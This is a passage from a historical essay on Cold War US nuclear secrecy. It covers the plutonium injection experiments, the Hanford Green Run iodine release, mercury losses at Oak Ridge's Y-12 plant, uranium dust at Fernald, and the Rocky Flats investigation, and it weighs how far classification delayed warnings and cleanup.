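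Michael Yesley (1995), a lawyer at Los Alamos, also stressed the effect of naming the subjects. He pointed out in *"Ethical Harm" and the Plutonium Injection Experiments* that scientific papers and official investigations had described the injections for decades without causing public concern. This weakens the case that classification alone kept the story quiet. Much of the reason was that the subjects were anonymous. Doctors had a good reason for keeping them so, since they normally protect patients' privacy, but officials also had a worse one, which was to avoid lawsuits. Researchers sometimes removed even a subject's initials from test results so that the person would have trouble making the connection and suing.

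### What ACHRE found

ACHRE's 14 members spent a year and a half on the inquiry and built a database of about 4,000 government-sponsored experiments. Most were tracer studies, in which researchers followed a small amount of radioactive material through the body. These probably did no physical harm. The committee also found several hundred deliberate releases of radiation into the environment, including the Green Run at Hanford in Washington State.

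The committee judged the plutonium and uranium injections unethical under the old principles that people should not deceive others or use them merely as tools, without relying on modern consent rules. One member disagreed with the majority's reading of the evidence on what the patients knew. The committee accepted that the researchers had wanted to protect workers and that the results still did so. It also thought the researchers could have got the same results honestly, since some people had written to the AEC to volunteer for radiation research. Yesley went further and argued that most of the patients would probably have agreed if asked. If so, the government gained almost nothing from the deception.

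ACHRE found that from about 1950 officials very rarely classified the existence of human radiation research. In 1955 the AEC's medical advisers reported that less than 5 per cent of the agency's medical programme was classified. A 1951 executive order allowed classification under the president's authority only for national security, but left in place any protection that a statute provided.

Officials could still keep information quiet without classifying it. In 1951 the Air Force's surgeon general sent colleagues conclusions about whole-body radiation and told them that the material was not classified but "should not be given general publicity". In March 1955 George LeRoy, an AEC adviser, told the Senate that a considerable amount of information had still not reached doctors and scientists. The AEC also sometimes denied sponsoring any human experiments while its own isotopes division was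 advertising their success, and ACHRE could not work out why.

The committee added in its interim report that secrecy was not necessarily the main obstacle to understanding this history. Records were scattered across the country, and agencies had lost or destroyed some of them, including the charts of two of the 18 patients. The Department of Energy's *Openness in Government* reports that the government put nearly 300,000 pages online. Many of the documents had never been classified, but officials had to declassify about 7,000.

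### Apologies, compensation and rules

ACHRE recommended compensation for people whom nontherapeutic experiments had physically injured. It also recommended apologies and payments where the government had hidden an experiment to avoid embarrassment or liability and so kept people from seeking redress. The second recommendation covered the families of all 18 plutonium patients, who would be compensated for the secrecy even though the committee could not show that the plutonium had hurt the patients. It also covered one zirconium patient and several people from wartime whole-body radiation experiments, but nobody knew who they were. For people whom researchers had wronged but not harmed, the committee thought an apology was enough.

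Clinton apologised in October 1995. In November 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to settle claims over 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium. Nearly all of the 12 were dead by then, so most of the money went to relatives.

The federal health department had already adopted comprehensive consent regulations in 1974, and the rest of the government had followed in 1991. The American Institute of Physics reported that ACHRE still gave "a qualified yes" when asked whether similar abuses could happen again, because some agencies could invoke national security to waive consent. The committee wanted to abolish every exemption. Clinton created a National Bioethics Advisory Commission and ordered agencies to review their policies.

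He also told agencies to keep records of classified human experiments permanently, but the government rejected ACHRE's proposal to keep a notice of every record it destroyed, calling it impractical. An executive order of April 1995 required agencies to declassify most historically valuable older records automatically within five years. It did not apply to Restricted Data, which DOE still had to review separately.

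## The Green Run release at Hanford

The Green Run of December 1949 is the best known of the deliberate releases that ACHRE investigated. Operators at Hanford, the plutonium factory in south-eastern Washington State, sent thousands of curies of iodine-131 up a smokestack so that the Air Force could practise tracking it. People living downwind knew nothing about the release until 1986. They then learned that Hanford had released more than eighty times as much iodine in the 1940s in the course of making plutonium.

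### What the Air Force wanted to learn

Hanford's reactors turned some of the uranium in their fuel into plutonium. To extract it, workers dissolved the used fuel in acid, which also released radioactive gases, chiefly xenon-133 and iodine-131. Instruments could detect these gases at a distance, so the Air Force hoped to use them to find Soviet plutonium factories and estimate their output.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Jack Healy, who monitored radiation at Hanford, noticed the fallout in an air filter on a nearby mountain. The United States could evidently detect a bomb test from the other side of the world, but factories were harder to detect. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, describes test flights in 1948 and 1949 in which aircraft tracked gases from Oak Ridge for up to 17 miles. At Hanford, where scrubbers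 by then cleaned the exhaust, the aircraft lost track of the gases within 2 miles.

*New documents reveal story behind green run* (1992), an article in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, reports that the scientists who wrote up the flights recommended trying again with Hanford's filters disconnected. On 25 October 1949 the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which ran Hanford for the AEC, agreed on a larger release.

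### Sixteen days instead of ninety

By 1949 Hanford usually let fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it. For the Green Run, the planners chose "green" fuel that had cooled for about 16 days, partly to imitate a Soviet plant that they assumed would be less careful. Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8.04 days, so about 25 per cent remains after 16 days, nearly 600 times the roughly 0.04 per cent that remains after 90 days. The planners also bypassed the scrubbers, which normally caught an estimated 90 per cent of the iodine, so roughly ten times as much of what remained could escape.

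The predicted release was almost 4,060 curies of iodine, but the classified report of 1950 put the actual release at about 7,800. Healy, who planned the run, offered a partial explanation in the Department of Energy's *Oral History of John W. Healy* (1995). He had intended to use fuel that had cooled for 20 days, but the operators loaded 16-day fuel without telling him. Since 18 per cent of the iodine remains after 20 days, the mistake would have raised the release by a factor of about 1.4. That would have brought it to less than 6,000 curies, so something else must account for the rest.

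The measurements were also poor. A sag in the sampling line collected moisture, which trapped almost all the iodine before it reached the instrument, so the 1950 report relied on an analysis of that moisture. In 1992 Maurice Robkin, a nuclear engineer at the University of Washington, tried a different method in a paper included in the Hanford Environment Dose Reconstruction Project's *Source Term Subcommittee*, a report by scientists who investigated Hanford's releases. He added up the original xenon readings, which gave 29,000 curies, and corrected an error in the detector's calibration, which cut the total to 16,000. Fuel of that age contains about 0.8 curies of iodine-131 for each curie of xenon-133, and he estimated that 85 per cent of the iodine had escaped. Multiplying these figures gives a release of about 11,000 curies of iodine-131, plus or minus 3,000.

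Robkin's figure is not statistically different from the original 7,800, and a document found later pointed to about 9,000. The 1950 report does not seem to have understated the release, even though it was written for a handful of cleared readers.

### The night of 2 December

The plan called for dry weather, a light wind from the west or south-west, and a temperature inversion to keep the gases off the ground. Healy had already postponed the run because of the weather, and he worried that the iodine would decay away if he waited much longer. Workers began dissolving the fuel at 8 p.m. on 2 December.

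At first the wind blew north over nearly empty country. At about two in the morning the wind died and then reversed, carrying the iodine over Richland, Pasco and Kennewick. Healy tried to get the Air Force lieutenant out of bed to send up the plane, but the lieutenant said he would wait until morning. The plume lingered for several days until a storm scattered it. The Air Force still detected it more than 100 miles away.

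Accounts differ on who decided the weather was acceptable for the test. One of the two contractor officials responsible for the test told GAO that the contractor had made that judgment. The other said the AEC had not wanted to proceed and the Air Force had decided to go ahead. Healy recalled making the decision himself, without pressure, though he warned that his memory of events 45 years earlier was fallible.

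Iodine on vegetation reached 400 times the level Hanford considered safe for livestock over the long term. Some animals' thyroids contained about 80 times the plant's limit. Workers picked up so much iodine on their shoes that they set off Hanford's radiation alarms, and Healy could not go back to his office for two weeks. Herbert Parker, who ran the plant's radiation protection, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but wrote that his staff would resist another such release.

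The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found little sign that the Green Run had been useful. The Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence do not mention it. A 1952 AEC report on how to detect plutonium factories included it only in a list of past uses of a certain instrument, and otherwise relied on Hanford's routine surveys. Plutonium factories released too little radioactivity for aircraft to detect from outside Soviet airspace, and flying inside it would have been dangerous.

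### The much larger routine releases

Between 1944 and 1947 Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131, mostly because it was rushing to make plutonium and had no filters. In 1945 it averaged more than 45,000 curies a month, which equals the Green Run release about every five days. ATSDR, the federal agency that studies exposure to toxic substances, puts the total up to 1972 at 740,000 curies. By its figures, the 1957 accident at Windscale in Britain released 20,000 curies and Chernobyl released 50 million.

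Hanford reduced its releases without any public pressure. After the AEC took over in 1947, its advisers concluded that wartime levels of risk were no longer appropriate. The plant cooled its fuel for longer, timed its releases more carefully around the weather, and began using scrubbers in 1948. By 1949 daily iodine releases had fallen to about a thousandth of their wartime peak. This is good evidence that people inside a secret programme can correct a hazard, although they did not tell the people who had already been exposed.

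Hanford sometimes hid its radiation monitoring from local farmers. In 1946 two security agents took Karl Herde, a Hanford biologist, around local farms and introduced him as an Agriculture Department expert testing an instrument that measured animals' "health and vigor". He held a radiation detector over the animals' thyroids while the owners were looking elsewhere. Herde later wrote that news of an iodine problem would have had "a tremendous public relations impact", but that some of the other radioactive substances might also have mattered for national defence.

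Officials had similarly mixed motives for secrecy about the Columbia River, which cooled the reactors. In 1954 Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of it to public fishing. His colleagues worried about the public reaction, and also that contamination figures could help an enemy calculate Hanford's plutonium output. Hanford gave the public no figures or warnings about contaminated fish until many years later. The risk of helping an enemy was a real reason to withhold the figures, but a much weaker reason not to tell people which fish to avoid.

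### How the releases became public

In the 1980s the Hanford Education Action League (HEAL), a citizens' group in Spokane, campaigned for access to the plant's records, and Karen Dorn Steele of the city's *Spokesman-Review* reported on the plant's safety. In 1986, after FOIA requests and growing public concern, DOE began releasing tens of thousands of pages that had been classified or otherwise unavailable. The *HTDS Guide*, a history by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), says the public first learned from these documents that Hanford had released substantial amounts of radioactive material.

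Those documents mentioned the Green Run only in passing. HEAL requested the 1950 report, and DOE released most of it in May 1989. In 1991 the Air Force declassified more passages, one of which mentioned "previous tests". HEAL then requested the document that described those tests, and the Air Force released most of it in August 1992. It turned out to be the report on the aerial surveys of Oak Ridge and Hanford.

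The Air Force still withheld several passages in 1993, saying that releasing them could compromise its missions. GAO staff with clearance read them and found no sign that anyone had intended the Green Run as a test of radiological weapons or of radiation's effects on people. HEAL could not have checked this itself, so the cleared auditors were useful.

Declassification could not recover the full record. Papers released in 1987 indicated that the Army had deliberately released several hundred curies of iodine at Hanford in December 1944 to see how far the wind would carry it. Nuclear Monitor reports that the detailed records were lost or destroyed. Healy, who arrived at Hanford that autumn, told interviewers he knew of only one deliberate release.

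### The dose and thyroid studies

CDC convened a panel of independent scientists to review the documents. The panel recommended estimating people's radiation doses and finding out whether a study of thyroid disease was feasible. Work on the dose estimates began in 1987. Battelle, a contractor that ran a DOE laboratory, did the research under a steering panel chosen by university deans. CDC took over management of the work from DOE in 1993.

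The researchers reconstructed the history of the reactor fuel to estimate how much iodine escaped each hour from 1944 to 1949. They ran the calculation 100 times with different assumptions to show its uncertainty, then used weather records to work out where the iodine went. In 1991 they estimated that Hanford had released 450,000 curies of iodine in its first three years, but after finding more records they raised the figure for 1944 to 1947 to nearly 685,000. Milk was the main source of exposure. Iodine settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children, whose thyroids are the most sensitive, drank the milk.

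From 1989 to 2002, researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle studied thyroid disease in 3,440 people who had lived near Hanford as children. They estimated each person's dose using the new models and participants' accounts of their lives. Each type of thyroid disease was about equally common at every dose. If Hanford's iodine had caused much disease, people with higher doses should have had more of it. CDC added that the rates were similar to those in other populations. People with higher doses had slightly less calcium in their blood, but still within the normal range, and the researchers could not explain why.

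Critics thought the result implausible. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study*, an article by an advocacy group, pointed out that children exposed to iodine-131 from Chernobyl had developed more thyroid disease. CDC had noted that people at Chernobyl received higher doses, and received them over weeks or months rather than the several years at Hanford. The study also depended on estimates of what people had drunk some forty years earlier. Errors in those estimates would put some people in the wrong dose group and make any real effect look smaller. Scott Davis, who led the study, told HealthDay in *No Cancer Link to Nuclear Site Found* that no study of this kind can guarantee "absolute proof".

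ACHRE had estimated that Hanford's releases of 1945 to 1947 would cause about 1.6 thyroid cancers among 3,200 exposed people. For the Green Run it estimated 0.04 cases among 30,000, or roughly one chance in 25 that the release caused even one. If these estimates are about right, the study, with 3,440 people, could easily have missed the effect. Hanford may have made a few people ill without visibly increasing the rate of disease. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* goes much too far in stating that the experiment caused long-term health problems for many people downwind.

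Many of these people, who call themselves downwinders, sued the companies that had run Hanford for the government. In 2005 a jury in Spokane awarded damages to two people with thyroid cancer but rejected other claims. The verdicts do not contradict the thyroid study, because jurors had to decide whether radiation had probably caused each plaintiff's illness, which the study could not determine.

### What a warning could have done

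Hanford gave no warning about milk in December 1949 because its scientists did not know about the danger, not because of secrecy. They were feeding iodine to sheep and worrying about grazing animals, but Healy said that he and Parker had missed that iodine could pass from pasture to people through milk. He thought Parker would have fought the Green Run if he had known. Secrecy may have prolonged this ignorance, because doctors and dairy scientists who might have thought of milk did not know there was iodine on the grass, but nobody can show that it did.

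Scientists understood the danger from milk by the late 1950s at the latest. Families could easily have followed an earlier warning by using stored milk or milk from farther away for two months, after which less than 1 per cent of the iodine remains. By the late 1950s the largest releases were long over, so disclosure would mainly have helped people who had already been exposed. Doctors could have checked their thyroids, and researchers could have asked parents what their children drank while they still remembered. The thyroid study began more than forty years after the worst exposures.

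ACHRE accepted that the Air Force had good reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run, because the Soviet Union could have disguised its factories if it had known the detection method. The committee distinguished this from hiding the risk to people. Hanford could have told its neighbours to stay indoors and keep their windows closed without explaining why. A warning about an unusual release, a few months after the Soviet test, might have given Moscow a clue, but a general warning about iodine on pasture seems unlikely to have revealed American intelligence methods.

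Secrecy also damaged the government's credibility. Tom Bailie, a farmer near Hanford, showed the committee a map of what he called a "death mile", where he said every family that drank the local water and milk had thyroid problems, disabled children or cancer. The committee doubted that any federally funded study could convince people like him, however good it was. If the thyroid study was right, secrecy had left them unable to believe reassuring findings that were true.

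### Other planned releases

GAO documented twelve other planned releases between 1948 and 1952, and warned that there might have been more. Eight were tests for radiological weapons, which would scatter radioactive material to make ground uninhabitable. Two took place at Oak Ridge and six at the Army's Dugway site in Utah. The other four, at Los Alamos, were experiments in tracking radioactive clouds, and two of them sent radioactivity over populated areas off the site.

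ACHRE later found that the list was far from complete. The Army had carried out 65 field tests at Dugway, releasing about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum. A briefing for President Truman called the risk negligible but warned that "an adverse public reaction might result" if people learned of the tests too early. Joseph Hamilton, who chaired the safety panel, worried that uranium prospectors would find the contamination with their Geiger counters. He proposed announcing the tests, but officials refused. The committee found no document explaining how publicity about the programme in general would have harmed national security.

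At Los Alamos, scientists used radioactive lanthanum in 244 explosions between 1944 and 1961 to test bomb components. They learned to fire when the wind was blowing away from the town and the laboratory, which usually sent the clouds towards sparsely populated land with Pueblo and Spanish-speaking communities. Many people in Los Alamos knew about the tests, but the first public mention seems to have been in a laboratory newsletter in 1963. Los Alamos says its first concerted effort to tell the Pueblo communities was in 1994.

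## Mercury at Oak Ridge and uranium dust at Fernald

Hanford's iodine-131 had mostly decayed within a couple of months, but two other weapons plants released materials that last much longer: mercury from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and uranium dust from a factory at Fernald, Ohio. Neighbours of both plants learned about the releases only in the mid-1980s, more than thirty years after they began. Y-12 staff had measured the mercury pollution for decades and kept the results secret, while Fernald's operators had barely measured the uranium dust.

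### Why Y-12 used mercury

Hydrogen bombs use a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen as fuel. Weapons designers wanted lithium-6, which produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron but makes up only about 7 per cent of natural lithium. ChemRisk's *Mercury Releases from Lithium Enrichment at the Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant* (1999), an independent study for the Tennessee Department of Health, explains that lithium-6 dissolves more readily in mercury than lithium-7, so mercury can help separate them. Researchers investigated several hundred alternatives and found no practical method that avoided mercury.

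The work became more urgent after a Soviet hydrogen bomb test in 1953. Y-12 took in about 24 million pounds of mercury, and for several years it held most of the world's supply. Staff called mercury "solvent" and lithium "alloy" in their documents. William Wilcox, a chemist who later led the plant's investigation of its mercury losses, explains in Y-12's *Union Carbide's Last 20 Years in Oak Ridge* (2013) that officials did not want the Soviet Union to know how large the American effort was or how much lithium-6 it was producing. That was a good reason for secrecy in the 1950s, since the amount of lithium-6 gave some idea of how many hydrogen bombs the country could build.

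### The missing mercury

Investigators have estimated the losses three times. The figures below are in pounds, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| | 1977 inventory | 1983 task force | ChemRisk, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To East Fork Poplar Creek | 470,000 | 239,000 | 280,000 |
| To the air | 30,000 | 51,000 | 73,000 |
| Spilled on the ground | 50,000 | 428,000 | no estimate |
| Not accounted for | 1,881,000 | 1,292,000 | no estimate |

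The creek figure fell in 1983 because the earlier team had doubled it, wrongly assuming that the laboratory had always filtered its water samples. The figure for spills rose because the task force added seven more spills. ChemRisk's air estimate was higher mainly because the task force had badly underestimated the ventilation in one of the main buildings.

Some of the missing mercury may never have reached Oak Ridge. Workers in a hurry did not weigh the arriving flasks, and witnesses remembered that some were only partly full. The task force guessed that this explained about half a million pounds of the missing mercury. The known losses were still serious. GAO's *Mercury Cleanup at Oak Ridge*, published in 2024, gives more than 700,000 pounds released and another 1.3 million unaccounted for.

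### Who knew

Y-12's staff knew from the beginning that mercury was escaping. By 1952 they were taking more than 6,000 air samples a year to protect workers. They also sampled the creek throughout the 1950s, mainly to keep track of a valuable metal. In 1955 staff at K-25, the neighbouring uranium enrichment plant, found that mercury levels had risen sharply where the creek joins a larger stream, and they suspected Y-12 was the source.

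The worst danger was methylmercury, which bacteria in water can make from mercury. It builds up in fish and can damage the nervous system of an unborn child whose mother eats them. Scientists recognised this only in the late 1960s. In 1970 Y-12 staff found high mercury levels in fish from the creek, so from then on they had the measurements and the knowledge to see the danger.

Secrecy kept other Oak Ridge scientists from seeing it. In 1975 K-25 staff tested the sediment downstream because they worried that the mercury came from their own plant, though colleagues had pointed to Y-12 twenty years earlier. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory drafted a report on the streams and unsuccessfully asked the federal office that oversaw Oak Ridge to pay for monitoring. A study in 1976 and 1977 found significant contamination in fish but could only suggest that Y-12 was a likely source.

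In 1977 DOE asked Union Carbide, the contractor that ran Y-12, to work out where the mercury had gone. Two employees spent two weeks writing a ten-page report, which officials classified because the total amount of mercury used was still secret, although large-scale lithium separation had ended about fifteen years earlier.

### A newspaper's request

In December 1981 two brothers named Gough, one of whom worked at the national laboratory, collected plants near the creek to support a research proposal. The laboratory confiscated the samples and reprimanded its employee, who left in June 1982 because he believed the affair had damaged his career. That year state officials learned in talks with DOE that there were classified reports on the mercury, and one official told a newspaper.

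The *Appalachian Observer*, a small weekly in Clinton, Tennessee, filed a FOIA request in November. Slavin (2018), its editor, recalls that DOE and Union Carbide had told state regulators the mercury data were classified, and that most people accepted this. He has an interest in his paper's role, but ChemRisk also credits the request with forcing the release. DOE published the inventory on 17 May 1983 with some passages removed.

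The public now had the loss figures, but DOE did not declassify the total amount of mercury until 1993. This suggests that officials could have published the losses in 1977 while protecting the figure that mattered to them. In a column published by Y-12 (2012), a long-serving employee defended the secrecy, arguing that people who were not there cannot know why the secrets seemed so vital. That is a fair warning about the 1950s, but it doesn't explain why DOE withheld the whole report in 1977 rather than only part of it.

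Representatives Al Gore and Marilyn Lloyd held a hearing in Oak Ridge that July. Wilcox's task force finished a 417-page classified report in August, and DOE released a public version in December. The task force marked all 1,228 documents it had collected as classified because it had no time to separate the secret ones from the rest. In the 1990s, researchers studying residents' health needed security clearances to see the full collection and had to search for records under the old code words. By 1995 DOE had made 414 of the documents public.

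### What an earlier warning would have changed

ChemRisk estimated how much mercury people near the plant had taken in between 1950 and 1990. It compared the results with the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) reference doses, which include wide safety margins, and with the levels at which studies had found no ill effects. Doses peaked from 1955 to 1958. The highest estimate for a child on a farm beside the creek was about 13 times the reference dose for inhaled mercury, but a third of the level at which studies of exposed workers had found no effects.

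The figures for fish were more worrying. For people who ate fish from the Clinch River or Poplar Creek more than once a week, the upper estimates stayed above the no-effect level until 1975. ChemRisk thought fish from Watts Bar, a reservoir downstream, put nearer 100 than 1,000 unborn children at risk in the late 1950s.

A warning in the 1950s could have kept children out of the creek and persuaded families not to eat vegetables grown beside it. It would not have covered fish, because nobody knew then that they were dangerous. A warning in 1970 could have covered fish, but the state did not post warnings at the creek until late 1982. Even by the lowest estimates, people who often ate fish from the Clinch River exceeded the reference dose for unborn children until 1975. Secrecy therefore probably prolonged the risk to some families by at least five years, though it did not cause most of the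 exposure.

Wilcox noted that dozens of other American plants, mostly chemical works, had discharged at least as much mercury as Y-12, so companies evidently did not need secrecy to pollute rivers. But he also describes an intense effort to study those plants after scientists learned about methylmercury around 1970. Y-12's mercury was more concentrated because it went into a very small stream, yet the public did not learn of the plant's losses until 1983. That delay of about thirteen years is the best available measure of the effect of classification at Oak Ridge.

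Earlier disclosure would probably have helped the mercury workers less, because the plant already knew the hazard and was testing their urine and moving them between jobs. Later studies of the workers found limited effects. *Health Hazard Evaluation Report* (1987) compared them with an unexposed group and found two significant differences, in muscle strength and a nerve test. A later study, *A Study of the Health Effects of Exposure to Elemental Mercury*, linked greater exposure to worse hand-eye coordination but not to dementia. Researchers had lost touch with many of the most heavily exposed workers, so the study may have missed some harm.

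### The feed plant at Fernald

From 1951 to 1985 National Lead of Ohio ran the Feed Materials Production Center at Fernald, about 20 miles north-west of Cincinnati. The plant made uranium ingots and rods to fuel reactors that produced weapons material. "Feed" meant the supply for those reactors, but many neighbours thought the factory made animal feed. One was Lisa Crawford, who rented a farmhouse across the road with her family. She told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that in 1984 she came home to find a man climbing out of her well, and that he would not say what he was doing. He had been testing for radioactive contamination.

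The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Agrees to Uranium Plant Cleanup in Ohio* reports that the Department of Energy admitted the Fernald plant had released at least 300,000 pounds of uranium dust into the air over three decades. Consultants working on the residents' lawsuit thought the true figure was significantly higher. In another Los Angeles Times article, *U.S. Figures on Radioactive Dust Disputed*, a department spokeswoman said it did not necessarily dispute the consultants' estimate but would not agree with it.

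DOE may not have known how much uranium dust Fernald released. The Washington Post reported in May 1989 that only a handful of the plant's 430 potential sources of dust had gauges. Many of those gauges were broken or inaccurate. Arjun Makhijani, a consultant, thought a precise estimate might be impossible.

The plant also contaminated groundwater, which alarmed people because the plant stood above an aquifer that supplied two million people. It was less clear how far the contamination had spread. When people within 10 miles asked Ohio's health department to test their wells, it found no radioactive contamination in the first 70, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Facility’s 1,000 Employees Face Bleak Prospects*.

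About 100 families formed Fernald Residents for Environmental Safety and Health, with Crawford as president. In January 1985 residents sued National Lead for $300 million on behalf of 14,000 people, claiming emotional distress and damage to property values. DOE offered $78 million in June 1989, and a federal judge approved the settlement that autumn. The plant's workers sued separately, saying National Lead had deliberately hidden the dangers of radiation from them. The company denied this, but the workers won a settlement of about $20 million in 1994 (Deseret News, 1994).

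Part of the residents' settlement paid for a large medical monitoring programme. The University of Cincinnati reports that, for more than 60 per cent of participants, radiation from the plant added less than 3.2 per cent to their lifetime natural exposure. An earlier warning would therefore have made little difference to the health of most participants, but it could have let families such as the Crawfords stop drinking from their wells or choose to live elsewhere.

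Classification seems to have mattered less at Fernald than at Y-12. Secrecy about weapons work helps explain why neighbours misunderstood the plant's name, but declassifying every file would not have shown how much dust had escaped from hundreds of places that nobody monitored. *Nuclear civil war in Ohio*, an essay in *Dissent*, argues that officials and managers hid the problems from the public and often from each other, which fits an organisation that avoided finding things out. Public attention might have forced the plant to install better gauges sooner, but the lack of any outside inspector explains the poor monitoring more directly.

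### Why nobody else inspected the plants

The Atomic Energy Act let the AEC, and later DOE, regulate the safety of its own weapons plants. The agency owned the factories, ordered the materials they produced, set their safety rules and checked whether contractors obeyed. Contracts required companies to follow the rules but protected them from paying for damage. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Energy Dept. Drops Appeal of Fernald Lawsuit" reports that National Lead's contract shielded it from liability, so the government, which the residents had not sued, had to pay the $78 million. The company had little to lose by leaving dust collectors in poor repair, and a DOE official who ordered repairs might have slowed production.

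The arrangement sometimes worked, as when Hanford cut its iodine releases in the late 1940s without outside pressure. But it depended on officials choosing safety over output, and nobody outside could check whether they did.

Congress passed strict laws on water pollution and hazardous waste in the 1970s, which the EPA and the states enforced. DOE argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants from the hazardous waste law. After the mercury disclosures an environmental group sued, and in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation v. Hodel* (1984) a federal court in Tennessee ruled that the law applied to Y-12. According to Y-12 (2011), managers then needed money and technical staff that nobody had budgeted for, while keeping up weapons production.

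Ohio also took DOE to court over Fernald. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that states could not fine the department for past breaches of the water and hazardous waste laws, and Congress changed the hazardous waste law the same year to allow fines. The dispute was now about who could punish a federal agency and had little to do with secrecy. However, secrecy had protected DOE from lawsuits for years, because people could not sue over pollution they did not know about.

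### The clean-up bill

DOE created an Office of Environmental Management in 1989 to clean up its sites. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) puts the department's environmental liability, the expected cost of the remaining work, at $544.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, more than four-fifths of the federal government's $666 billion total. The office was still working at 15 sites in 2025 and thought the cleanup could last until 2122.

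GAO does not break down DOE's cleanup liability by cause, but most of it would exist without secrecy, because making plutonium and enriched uranium produces dangerous waste anyway. Cleaning up the mercury at Y-12, the clearest example of pollution hidden by classification, will cost at least another $3.2 billion and take until 2043. That is about 0.6 per cent of the liability, and classification did not cause most of the spills.

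Many of the most expensive decisions have come since the worst of the secrecy ended. GAO estimates that DOE could save up to $210 billion by setting some of Hanford's remaining waste in a cement-like grout. The federal government's total environmental liability rose from $212 billion in 1997 to $666 billion in 2024. Some of that increase may come from old, unrecorded contamination, but GAO mostly blames weak management and undecided clean-up plans.

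Secrecy probably made the clean-up more expensive by delaying it. Contamination is usually cheaper to deal with before it spreads through soil and groundwater, and officials who could not discuss the mercury openly could not easily ask Congress for money to remove it. Security also adds to the cost of the clean-up. Two of Y-12's four contaminated buildings stand inside a high-security area, and officials told GAO that avoiding work there could cut labour costs by more than 40 per cent. DOE is moving the fence, at an estimated cost of $265 million.

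## How workers and reporters exposed Rocky Flats and Paducah

The public learned about the mercury at Oak Ridge because a newspaper asked for records. At two other weapons plants, Rocky Flats in Colorado and Paducah in Kentucky, people who had worked there revealed the hazards. Managers at Rocky Flats, which shaped plutonium, concealed how badly they were handling the waste. Paducah enriched uranium, and its managers did not tell most workers that some of it contained plutonium.

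### An engineer goes to the FBI

Rocky Flats, 16 miles north-west of Denver, made the plutonium parts that set off nuclear weapons. Rockwell International ran the plant for DOE from 1975. James Stone, who joined as an engineer in 1980, studied a plan to pump toxic sludge out of the plant's waste ponds and mix it with cement into blocks called pondcrete. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Tightens Rules Regarding Whistleblowers Who Qualify as Original Sources* describes his 1982 memo, which predicted that the pipes would not remove the sludge properly and that the blocks would fall apart. Rockwell laid him off in March 1986 and made the blocks anyway.

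Stone then told an FBI agent that he believed people at the plant had committed environmental crimes. The agent used this information to obtain a search warrant, according to Clement, Keisler and colleagues, the government's lawyers in *Rockwell Int'l Corp. v. United States*. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that about 75 FBI and EPA officers raided the plant on 6 June 1989. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019) reported that they seized 135 boxes of records there and 49 more from DOE offices in Albuquerque.

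Stone was probably not the only source. The grand jury that later heard the case traced the investigation to evidence in the files of Colorado's health department, and *Rocky Flats Raid and Closure*, in A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado, also credits a memo released at a 1987 congressional hearing.

According to Special Grand Jury 89-2's *Colorado Federal District Court Report of the Federal District Special Grand Jury* (1992), DOE resisted the federal hazardous waste law, in force since November 1980, at Rocky Flats as it had at Y-12, and conceded slowly even after losing the Y-12 case in 1984. The jurors wrote that from January 1985 until the raid, DOE turned down nearly every request by the EPA or the state to inspect the plant, citing "national security" or lack of jurisdiction. In 1987 it applied for a permit to burn hazardous waste in a new incinerator but would not let the EPA see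 it.

Some of the plant's work was secret for good reason, because the shape of a plutonium part reveals something about the weapon. But an incinerator does not, and DOE could have arranged clearances for a few inspectors. According to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry, officials often told members of the public who asked about hazards that the records were classified.

### What the investigators found

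The grand jury heard 110 witnesses over more than two years. The Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats* (1993) describes a chemical operator's testimony that he had regularly warned his foreman about leaking pondcrete. The foreman told him to cap the soft blocks with concrete to fool inspectors. In February 1989 workers spilled chromic acid, which reached the sewage plant. Operators sprayed the contaminated water over frozen fields, and it ran off into nearby creeks.

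DOE was in no position to catch such things. In 1985 only two of its about 55 employees at the plant worked on environmental and safety issues, both part-time. The jurors wrote that when Rockwell wanted to tell regulators or reporters something, it usually drafted the letter and a DOE employee had it retyped on department letterhead.

Some of the most alarming allegations led to no charges. A prosecutor told the jurors that, under a Supreme Court decision, no federal law stopped DOE or its contractors from putting radioactive material into rivers and reservoirs. The jurors therefore left that evidence out of their report. They also did not try to determine whether the plant had endangered anyone's health. Prosecutors found no effect outside the plant from the conduct Rockwell admitted, but noted that they had not done a health survey.

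The most dramatic claim was that workers had secretly burned waste at night after DOE ordered an incinerator in Building 771 to shut down in December 1988. Prosecutors concluded that this had not happened, but the lead FBI agent, Jon Lipsky, believed it had. In *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions*, Hassler (1994) wrote that no other principal member of the team agreed with Lipsky. Hassler had worked on the case at the Justice Department, so he was defending colleagues, but the doubters he cited included the Denver prosecutor who had pushed hardest for a tough settlement.

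The prosecutors did find that Building 771 had treated hazardous waste. DOE had claimed that the building's incinerator was exempt from the waste law because it recovered plutonium, though it had recovered none since at least 1980. The prosecutors brought no charge over this because DOE itself had endorsed the practice, so secrecy had protected government policy rather than a contractor acting on its own.

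### The plea and the sealed report

By August 1991 the grand jurors wanted to indict five Rockwell managers, three DOE managers, Rockwell itself, and EG&G, which had replaced it. They did not know that prosecutors had been negotiating with Rockwell for nine months. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals. An abstract of a congressional report, *Report charges feds pulled punches on criminal probe*, says that the deal also shielded Rockwell and its workers from other federal and state prosecution.

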